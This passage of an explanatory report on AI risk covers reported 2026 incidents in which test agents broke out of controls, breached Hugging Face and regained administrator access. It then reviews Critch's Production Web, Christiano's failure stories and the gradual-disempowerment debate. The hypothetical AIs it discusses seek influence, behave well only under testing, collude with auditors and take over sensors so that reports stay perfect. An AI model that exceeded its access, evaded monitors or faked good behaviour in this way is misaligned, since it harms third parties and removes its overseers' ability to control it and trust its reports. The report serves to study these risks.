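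IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, which call for a different remedy from retraining. OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and connected the monitors to staff on call around the clock. It says that the current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it makes this claim knowing what to look for. The new rule for responding to alarms may matter more, since the run continued in June because nobody saw a need to stop it. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work.

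### Which incidents had a common cause

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving unauthorized access to a real organization. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the startup Irregular, had left the environment online.

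Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular. The companies blamed a misconfiguration, while Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, likewise attributes the incidents at all three companies to a misconfigured environment. But OpenAI has said its incident with Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

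| Incident | Who managed the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI | The agents defeated its controls |
| OpenAI's separate incident | Irregular | Misconfigured environment |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Irregular | Misconfigured environment |
| Meta's incident | Irregular | Misconfigured environment |

The incidents at Irregular are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the industry, because several developers relied on one contractor and a similar error affected them all. They are not independent evidence that three companies had trained misaligned models, but they do not rule out problems with the models. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three Claude models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that their targets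 were real. Until then, a model that believed it was attacking fictional companies could do what its developer wanted and still harm a real one. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), Anthropic suggested that a prompt telling Claude it had internet access might have changed its behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face may be less exceptional than OpenAI's description implies. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. OpenAI's invitation to METR was a step toward independent investigation, but an investigator that needs the company's consent for its dates, questions and published text has much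 less power than a regulator with a right of access.

### Pauses and the pressure not to pause

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It later paused training and changed its organization, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated entry.

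These pauses mostly concerned particular tests and models. It is harder for a company to stop developing more capable AI while its rivals continue. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

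Such a condition is fairly direct evidence of competitive pressure, because it makes a company's caution depend on how far behind its rivals are. If every leading developer adopted it, none would pause unless it had a clear lead. The change does not show that competition caused the July attack or OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the outage. But it is relevant to the remedy, since a pause that no company will make alone may require an agreement or a law that binds them all.

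### What the replacement test shows

The evidence clearly indicates that the harm to Hugging Face would not have occurred if every AI had done what its principal wanted. An agent that followed OpenAI's instructions would have attacked only its assigned software and accepted failure when the task proved impossible. Examining the agents explains more in this case than in any other. It is less certain that obedience would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, because an obedient model could have broken into a real company by mistake.

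The second question is what happens when the AI stays the same but its surroundings change. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products. Whether the instructions are part of the AI or its surroundings is a matter of definition, but it is reasonable to treat them as surroundings because staff choose them for each run. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed the figure in either report.

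Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. It would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had found both the credentials and the first way in. Seven agents would have had much less help, though. OpenAI could also have removed the impossible tasks, kept the agents properly apart or stopped the run in June. Together, such changes would very probably have prevented the attack without any retraining.

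Either better agents or a better-run test would probably have prevented the attack, and OpenAI controlled both. It could shut down the test within a day, whereas changing a model's tendencies takes longer and is harder to verify. But even if OpenAI made the test safer, the same model might behave badly in the next setting where someone leaves a safeguard off.

The test also treats the model as fixed, although OpenAI's own training had shaped it. As with the sales models of El and Zou, the incentives came before the misaligned agent, but nobody has trained a second model without the faulty rewards to see how much they mattered. Substituting another model might not have helped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, whose later training also differed, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems.

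## The Production Web: whether firms run by aligned AI could still harm humanity

OpenAI could stop the attack on Hugging Face by ending a test. By contrast, in 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who researches AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, described an economy that people could no longer stop because they depended on it for their basic needs. He thought such an economy could arise even if the AI in each firm served that firm well. Several researchers replied to his post that an AI that lets its owners die is not serving them, so the scenario must involve misaligned AI.

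### An economy that stops needing people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario called the Production Web. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and some firms replace even their chief executives. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

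The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, and they begin to trade with one another. Together they can supply materials, power, buildings and almost any machine, so they no longer need firms outside the group. One of them develops software that does engineers' work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

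For a while people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the payment records they need to understand what the firms are doing. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts offer little help, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people cannot live without them. The firms then have less and less reason to keep anyone content. Their operations gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

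Christiano, who became Critch's main critic, has described the same loss of control. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people delegate their work to a collective system much more powerful than they are, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change. By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it, and most of them would be machines.

The scenario assumes that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. One admirer of the post found this unconvincing because big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Such delays would give people more time to react, but firms would still face pressure to become more efficient.

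### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Critch retells the story with different participants, and every version ends in human extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency take over most of the economy in little more than a year.

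He uses these variations to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process, which reaches the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the group keeps going if one person wanders off, and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and people can change places without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than holding one person back. Critch thinks that in AI policy, similarly, aligning or shutting down one company may do less than changing the conditions under which all companies compete.

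To find such a process, he looks for a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from the usual course. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition, since a firm that delays automation loses business to one that does not. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms. An analyst would therefore ask whether there are monopolies or unions and whether regulators are likely to side with the industry.

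Critch advises against treating these processes as agents. Competition has no goals, but it can still push firms towards automation, much as the chain of dams could flood a town. He also applies the idea to war. Suppose two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and a detector wrongly reports an attack. The result may be the same whether software launches the weapons or an officer launches them under standing orders. Either a better detector or less distrust between the countries would make this war less likely.

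Critch wrote all the endings himself, so the variations illustrate the concept better than they support the prediction. To show that a real process is robust, researchers would have to change its participants and see whether the outcome persists. The pricing experiments did something like this, and high prices persisted after some changes of seller but not others. Outcomes in an automated economy could likewise persist after some changes of participants but not others.

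### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Two years before Critch's post, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) also described a catastrophe that does not begin with a single all-powerful AI. He presented it in two parts and assumed in both that people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

In the part he called "going out with a whimper", the harm comes from pursuing measurable proxies for what people want. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting someone to vote for a candidate, but poorly for helping that person work out which candidate would bring about the society they want. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so measurable goals increasingly displace those that are hard to measure. Companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and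 capturing regulators. Police forces improve the public's reported sense of security by hiding their failures. Investors who want to change the world have advisers who persuade them that they have done so. People correct the worst proxies for a time, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People then hand that work to machines too, and those machines pursue some measurable target of their own.

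The other part of *What failure looks like*, "going out with a bang", describes AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may not remove it, since appearing to behave well is another way to gain influence. These systems make themselves useful until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off so many automation failures that people cannot recover. After that, they gain more by competing for control than by cooperating.

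The whimper resembles the Production Web in many ways. Competition matters in both, since Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind. But Critch and Christiano locate the fault in different places. About a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), about an economy that people can judge only by its results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme and an automated factory colludes with its auditors. Owners respond by penalizing any fraud discovered later and installing more cameras and sensors. This works for years, while the world becomes too complicated for anyone to follow. Eventually the machines take over the sensors, so the reports stay perfect while people die or lose all control.

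No country in this story can stop the process alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Even so, Christiano held that every machine in it is misaligned, because each pursues results that look good to people instead of the safety those results are supposed to indicate. In his view, the problem is not that machines trying to help people get in one another's way.

### Which decision by which AI goes wrong

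AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the same objection to the Production Web. She thought the management assistants failed to serve their own users and owners, which is the usual kind of misalignment. Critch asked her to name one decision in the story that showed this.

Christiano in turn asked Critch to explain the decisions of an aligned chief executive. An aligned firm would also be fully automated, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as possible, and he could not see when it would start using its resources against its shareholders. He asked why the firm's AI would not discuss the danger with the board if the firm was heading for disaster. He also argued that if food and oxygen were running out, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

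Critch answered that by then the board would have given up the meetings where such a conversation could happen. At first the automated chief executive checks its plans with the board regularly. The board comes to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and increasingly tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." None of the boards wants to lose control, and each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a bargain, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

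Christiano considered this AI a textbook case of misalignment. In his view, alignment research has failed at its main task if a system keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants, or if it behaves well only when somebody can check.

His argument is stronger for the end of the story. An automated chief executive that foresaw the board members' deaths and carried on without telling them would be failing its principal, even if it had written orders to go faster. It is clear without hindsight that the board wanted to live. But the earlier stages do not require the AI to hide anything. It might warn the board truthfully, and the board might continue anyway because stopping alone would ruin the company without saving anyone. Robodebt also went ahead after a correct warning from lawyers. Anthropic was in a similar position to Critch's boards when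 it dropped its pledge to pause.

### How quickly small errors add up

Part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Christiano used it mostly as a yes-or-no property, while Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He considered it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, and gave an example:

1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If an AI makes a million decisions and each has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, it will almost certainly get some wrong, about 100 on average. This leads to disaster only if a single error is enough to cause one and nobody can undo it.

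If people catch and reverse 99 out of every 100 errors, the chance of an uncorrected dangerous error falls to one in a million per decision, and the chance of getting through a million decisions without one rises to about 37%. If they catch all but one error in 10,000, that chance rises to about 99%. The example is therefore an argument for keeping the ability to correct mistakes, which Critch's boards give up when they cancel their meetings.

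The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all the decisions come from copies of one model, and there is a 0.01% chance that the model has a fault that ruins everything, the chance of success is 99.99% however many decisions the copies make. But if the fault exists, it affects every copy at once, and the firms may have no sound system left to help them recover, as in Christiano's "bang".

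Critch offered the figures as a warning about language, not as a forecast. They serve that purpose, but they do not show that nearly aligned systems will drift away from human interests. An AI that slightly misunderstands what its board wants might ask for guidance and improve, and its errors would then shrink instead of multiplying. Critch acknowledged this possibility but doubted that it would hold for AI that is only roughly aligned.

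### What it costs to look after people

Critch also argued that owners who care about people will lose to owners who care only about acquiring more resources. This is a claim about growth rates, so a simple model can test it. Suppose that capital grows by 10% a year when its owner reinvests all the returns. An owner who spends a share s of the returns on people has, after t years, the following fraction of a full reinvestor's capital:

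[(1 + 0.1 × (1 − s)) / 1.1]^t

The table starts each owner with one unit of capital.

| Share of returns spent on people | Growth per year | Capital after 100 years | Compared with a full reinvestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 13,800 | 100% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 12,600 | 91% |
| 10% | 9% | 5,500 | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 130 | 1% |

Christiano's position fits the second row. He expected that keeping people safe and maintaining their present quality of life would take a very small part of a rich automated economy's output. An owner who pays for this falls behind too slowly for competition alone to remove them in any period that matters. In his example, someone saves 95% of their returns while the average is 99%. He estimated that their share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In this model it falls by only about 30%, so he understated his case. He added that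 taxes usually move much more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humanity is tiny, but he worried about the early years, when automated firms are still small and ruthless ones might pull ahead before anyone organizes against them. In the model, if looking after people costs a fixed sum each year equal to half of the first year's returns, the owner has 69% as much capital after ten years as an owner who reinvests everything, and 57% as much after 20. The figure levels off at about half, so most of the loss comes in the first 20 years. But if the fixed sum is larger than the first year's returns, the owner's capital shrinks from the start and eventually runs out.

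Like spending, meetings with the board can make a firm fall behind, because they slow it down and so lower its returns. Suppose a firm that holds such meetings grows by 10% a year, and a rival that has abolished them grows by 20%. If they start with equal capital, the first firm will have only 18% as much as its rival after 20 years. A gap that large would put real pressure on Critch's boards.

Christiano replied that the owners of a well-aligned AI would not need to check on it every day. It could act as fast as any rival and still hand over the proceeds when asked. On this view, slow meetings put a firm at a disadvantage because its AI is poorly aligned, and better alignment research would reduce that disadvantage. Critch expected the boards to deploy AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, well before it was reliable enough for humanity as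 a whole. In that case, progress in alignment would mostly lead to earlier deployment.

The arithmetic therefore supports Christiano's view if people are cheap to support and AI needs little supervision. Competition is then too weak to force owners to abandon human interests, and the main danger is AI that does not do what its owners want. If support or supervision is expensive in the early years, competition can remove the careful owners within a few decades. Aligning each AI with its owner would then help less unless the owners also agreed on rules.

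### Whether aligned AI could negotiate the rules

Kosoy thought that aligned AI could solve this problem too. Its owners could ask it to design AI systems that cooperate with one another. Even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw some chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research, but thought it plausible that aligning each AI with its own principal would be enough to produce cooperation. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives would not independently notice the danger, propose a plan to their boards and approach the other companies.

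Critch hoped for such a bargain but did not expect it to arise by default. He feared that groups pursuing simple goals such as growth would cooperate more easily than groups with complicated human values. In his example, a business culture focused only on efficiency spreads through one country, too gradually to alarm its leaders. The country becomes more productive, and its rival copies the methods to keep up. Eventually, the efficiency-focused parts of both countries work together better than the two governments do.

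Christiano did not see why they would. If American and Chinese factories shared their designs freely, they might produce more in total, but an American firm that gave its designs away would lose to one that sold them. Competition selects firms that protect their own profits, and those firms have the same difficulties in bargaining as any other. Critch replied that two companies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. They could, but so could companies that serve human interests, so this does not explain why the others would have an advantage.

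The pricing experiments complicate both views because the agents coordinated in ways that benefited their owners at the buyers' expense. Kosoy's argument is more convincing when a harm threatens the principals themselves, as extinction would. If a harm hurt owners no more than C8 hurt DuPont's shareholders, they would have much less reason to ask their AI for a bargain that prevents it.

Critch's preferred remedy is for developers to align AI from the beginning with society as well as with its users, by which he means making its workings transparent and its benefits and fairness easy for others to verify. He thinks giving everybody a more powerful loyal assistant could make society less stable, because people would fight over what the assistants were doing. He wants more newcomers to study bargaining and cooperation, but he does not ask existing alignment researchers to stop their work.

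Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper on AI safety, wrote in a summary of the debate that the Production Web requires failures of both alignment and coordination. He thought the story would no longer be very plausible if either failure were removed or greatly reduced, and Critch agreed. Under the replacement test, either aligning every AI or changing the competitive conditions would probably prevent the catastrophe, so they disagreed largely about which was more achievable and where another researcher would do more good. Critch's agreement weakens the bolder reading of his scenario, in which perfectly loyal AI leads to extinction.

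Researchers still disagreed about how soon people could reach a bargain. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown. On his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together account for roughly 40% of the world economy. He argued that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and that they have avoided a nuclear war. If their AI advisers honestly told them that unregulated competition would kill them, he expected them to act. Someone suggested that two governments might instead trust AI advisers that were loyal but bad at judging the risk of war. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that incompetent.

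Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would compete by giving up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at about 3% at most. Neither figure came from a model, so they show how he ranked the dangers, not how likely each one is. Shulman allowed that the balance of power he relied on could change if AI enabled small firms or countries to match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

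## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence as institutions stop needing people

Critch's Production Web was a story about firms. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the worry to governments and culture. They describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which AI improves in small steps and takes over more of the work that institutions need, and people lose influence over those institutions as a result. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and could even end in human extinction, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

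### The argument, premise by premise

Institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. This works even if an institution doesn't care about anyone's welfare. An employer has to offer pay that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out its orders, and a broadcaster needs an audience.

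David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", applied the idea to democracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that democracy came from competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment, because countries became richer and stronger in war when they schooled ordinary people and gave them a share in government. This is probably at most part of the explanation, since the Soviet Union also educated its citizens and built a huge army but gave ordinary people very little power.

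AI then replaces people in nearly every role, including artist, adviser and companion, because it works better or costs less. Anyone who declines to use it falls behind competitors who do, as in the Production Web.

Explicit controls such as voting also weaken. Elections may continue, but if politicians ask AI systems what the law is and which bills to pass, the people voters elect decide less. A government whose soldiers and police are machines also has less to fear from ignoring an election.

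The economy, the state and culture affect one another. Firms that profit from replacing their staff can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for the state to tax or restrict them. Automation also weakens a safeguard against harmful beliefs. In the past, a group whose beliefs left its members unable to work or defend themselves lost out to other groups. If machines do the work and the fighting, such beliefs harm the group much less.

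The last step is the least certain, because the same links could also help people keep their influence. Voters who still had power could make the state tax the firms, and the money could keep those voters influential. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the argument also assumes technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unrest or a collapse in consumer spending might interrupt that progress.

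### A state that lives on AI profits

A small model shows how the state's incentives would change. Suppose a country's workers earn 60 a year, its AI firms make a profit of 40, and the state taxes both at 30%. Later the firms replace most of the workers. Wages fall to 6 and profits rise to 294.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 2% |
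| Net effect on revenue of schooling that costs 1 and raises wages by 10% | +0.8 | −0.82 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | 6% | 0.2% |

Before the change, even a government that cared only about money would pay for the schooling, but afterwards it would lose money by doing so. The strike also loses nearly all its force. This difference is larger than the table shows, because a strike today would also reduce the firms' profits.

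But the state is now three times as rich and could afford the schooling far more easily. Automation gives it less reason to look after people but more money to do so. If voters can still remove the government, they may end up better off than before, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that voters' control over the government will weaken too.

### What oil states show

Oil offers a partial test, because a state can earn a lot from it with the labour of very few citizens. Political scientists call states that live on such income rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence.

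The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for accountability, and that oil also pays for the security forces. But poor or divided countries might depend more on oil for other reasons, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they came to rely on oil and minerals.

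Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. After governments took over their oil industries, oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. If that is right, AI's effect would depend on who collects the profits. A state that taxed AI firms heavily would resemble an oil state, while a state that failed to tax them would stay poor and the firms would gain the independence instead.

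Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in where their money comes from. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and their army is made up of people. Even an oil monarchy has to hire soldiers, whom AI might replace. Several Gulf states give their citizens free health care and secure jobs but little say in government. The evidence from oil therefore supports predictions of lost influence better than predictions of lost welfare, and it barely supports predictions of extinction.

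### Whether people could ask their AIs for a warning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment could continue to its end if each AI reliably served its own principal and cost little more than an AI that didn't. People could ask their AIs what a policy would lead to and, if the outcome was bad, ask what to do instead and then do it. Kosoy and Christiano had raised much the same objection to the Production Web.

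The objection holds even if people don't cooperate. Suppose everyone who owns capital has a loyal AI manage it. Each AI can copy whatever strategy works for the most ruthless investor, so each owner keeps roughly the same share of a growing economy. AI safety researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, people who already own capital keep their share, but many people own very little apart from their ability to work.

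One of the paper's authors conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient. He thought this depended on how hard it is for people to coordinate, and feared that they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open." In his example, a government installs an AI slightly more capable than any human. Some officials want its written principles to favour world peace, others want them to favour the national interest, and the AI ends up with an inconsistent mix of both. It never achieves global cooperation. Factions keep editing its principles until it mainly serves the growth of one power structure, even though it has never disobeyed its instructions.

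People also may not ask an AI for advice, or may ignore its advice. Another participant in the debate gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have advised against them. A president who ignored economists would probably ignore an AI that gave the same advice. Robodebt also went ahead against correct advice.

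The same commenter pointed out that an AI's loyalty is harder to judge when a person's preferences conflict. Someone may want a good life in thirty years and also want an assistant that never questions their religion or their party. An AI that respects the second wish may be fully loyal even if the person ends up miserable, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned.

Greenblatt's objection is most convincing for harms that are large and easy to recognize, such as famine, because almost everyone would act on a credible warning. It is less convincing for a slow loss of influence in which every step brings cheaper goods or better services. An honest AI might accurately report the long-run harm, and its owner might still accept it for the immediate benefits.

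### Whether a few people would keep control

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, agrees that society's concern for human interests depends partly on human labour. But he expects the result to be a concentration of power among humans, or a takeover by plainly misaligned AI, rather than everyone losing power. He assumes that developers can prevent their AIs from telling serious lies or falsifying measurements, that no powerful society gives AIs property rights before it is confident in their alignment, and that no world war breaks out. Under those conditions, owners and politicians can see what their AIs are doing and change them.

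One of the paper's authors replied that he could picture serious disempowerment without any of these conditions failing completely, though he expected the one on AI rights to fail first. Roger, still unconvinced, asked for a concrete story in which shareholders lose their purchasing power. He also asked why, if the economy were building gold statues to AI gods while people starved, no politician would win an election by promising to stop it.

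Tom Davidson, who studies AI and concentrated power, reached a similar view in notes he described as very rough. He guessed, without calculating it, that the disempowerment of all humans after alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He reasons that wages may vanish, but humans will own the machines by default. If AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also asked how a handful of presidents and chief executives could all lose power without coordinating to prevent it, if each had a truthful and superintelligent adviser.

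*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* starts from the same possibility. It assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and warns that this could produce states that are unaccountable to their citizens and more stable than any earlier dictatorship.

The two outcomes would look alike to most people for a long time. In the tax model, workers who strike have lost leverage whether three tycoons own the AI firms or nobody effectively controls them. Davidson accepts that this could happen without a coup if elites let markets run. The distinction matters more for prevention, because guarding against a coup means watching a few powerful people, while drift could continue even if all of them acted legally.

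### Taxes, savings and shell games

Proposals to tax AI and share out the money assume that the state will still want to do this. Jan Kulveit thinks people often reason this way without noticing. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes how people move the hard part of a problem to a system that nobody is examining at that moment. When asked about lost wages, they rely on the state to redistribute income, and if asked why the state would do that, they rely on voters or culture. He calls his essay a subjective account, and it cannot show that any particular objector is wrong.

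Relying on a second institution can work, since one control can make up for another's weakness. It failed at DuPont because liability, regulation and reputation all depended on information that the company held. Kulveit's argument implies a similar shared weakness, because people's influence over the economy, the state and culture depends in each case on being needed. If voting turned out to work even when the state didn't need people, the three would not share this weakness, and the objection about taxes would hold.

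Savings are a less secure replacement for wages than they seem. A worker can keep earning if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. People who live on capital therefore depend more on the state to protect their property. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could not share directly in those firms' growth. One reply is that such limits would restrict AIs at least as much as people. That is a fair answer to the fear that AIs will own everything, but the gains would still go to the few investors with access.

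Davidson is also optimistic because people can study a gradual process as it happens, with AI to help them, whereas a coup may leave no chance to react. He thinks slight misalignment may not last, because millions of fairly well-aligned systems could work on improving alignment. Both arguments require people to notice the problem while they still have the power to respond. Davidson describes how they might fail to notice it in time, since companies might not offer AI that is truthful about subjects that embarrass them, and governments might prefer AI that flatters their motives. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he doubts it would have a large effect, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might extend to other subjects.

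### Loyal to whom

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that AI developers may be deceiving themselves about "the identity of the 'we'" they expect AI to be aligned with. People racing to build AI for their nation may believe they control the project, though the rivalry between nations largely determines what they can do.

Kulveit expects AI inside an institution to serve that institution. In his reply to Davidson, he posed a dilemma about the US government's AI systems. If they are loyal to the government itself, officials may end up approving whatever the systems recommend, and no human has much real power. If they are loyal to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and correct the AI, and why an AI loyal to the state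 wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. The second question is hard to answer for a state with a clear constitution, but easier for an agency like the one that ran Robodebt, whose managers pursued a savings target that conflicted with the law they administered.

Kulveit cites the British monarchy as evidence that a formal title does not guarantee power. Medieval kings had a real say in customs duties and could spend the money. The present king has neither power, although Britain's tax office still collects revenue in his name. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II lost his throne. The history therefore supports the claim that someone can keep a title without the power, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without a fight.

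Much of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned", which the participants use in at least four ways.

| What an aligned AI does | Who relies on this meaning | Does gradual disempowerment remain possible? |
|---|---|---|
| What its developer wants and approves, with tolerable compromises where those wants conflict | Kulveit, in reply to Davidson | Yes, in his view |
| What serves its own user, including honest warnings, at little extra cost | Greenblatt and Davidson | Much less likely, though a few people may gain most of the power |
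| What serves the institution that runs it | Kulveit, on government AI | Yes |
| What humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer | Kulveit, as the most demanding standard | No |

But Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about the risk itself. When Kulveit spelled out the weakest meaning, Davidson said that even with AI of that kind, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

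The first question of the replacement test is whether the harm would remain if every AI did what its principal wants. The answer depends on who the principals are. If every person had their own equally capable AI, aligning it would remove much of the danger. But if the principals are mostly firms and agencies, better alignment could speed up disempowerment, just as it raised prices in the pricing experiments.

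To answer the second question, we can keep the AI the same and change the rules. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone money that they must invest, and let them spend only the returns. In the tax model, a law that gave citizens half of the AI firms' profits would bring them 147 a year before tax, well over the 60 they used to earn in wages. But shareholders cannot go on strike, so the factories would keep running if the government stopped the payments. New rules could therefore prevent poverty fairly easily, but protecting people's influence would require a means of enforcement that does not depend on their labour, such as courts or armed forces that the government cannot simply replace.

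Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better, much as adults make better decisions than ten-year-olds. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has not lost control in any worrying sense, because she can refuse the next operation. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the danger begins when people can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over. Davidson's point is a good reason not to treat every delegated decision as a loss, but it does not justify an irreversible transfer unless people are very sure of the AI.

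### What 1.5 million conversations can measure

Evidence about AI's effect on individuals is easier to collect than evidence about its effect on governments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud had also co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

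They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead them into thinking the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature against their own values, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

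A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the level of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Transcripts rarely reveal what a user truly values, so the ratings mostly cover the potential for disempowerment. The researchers searched separately for signs that it had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

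| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
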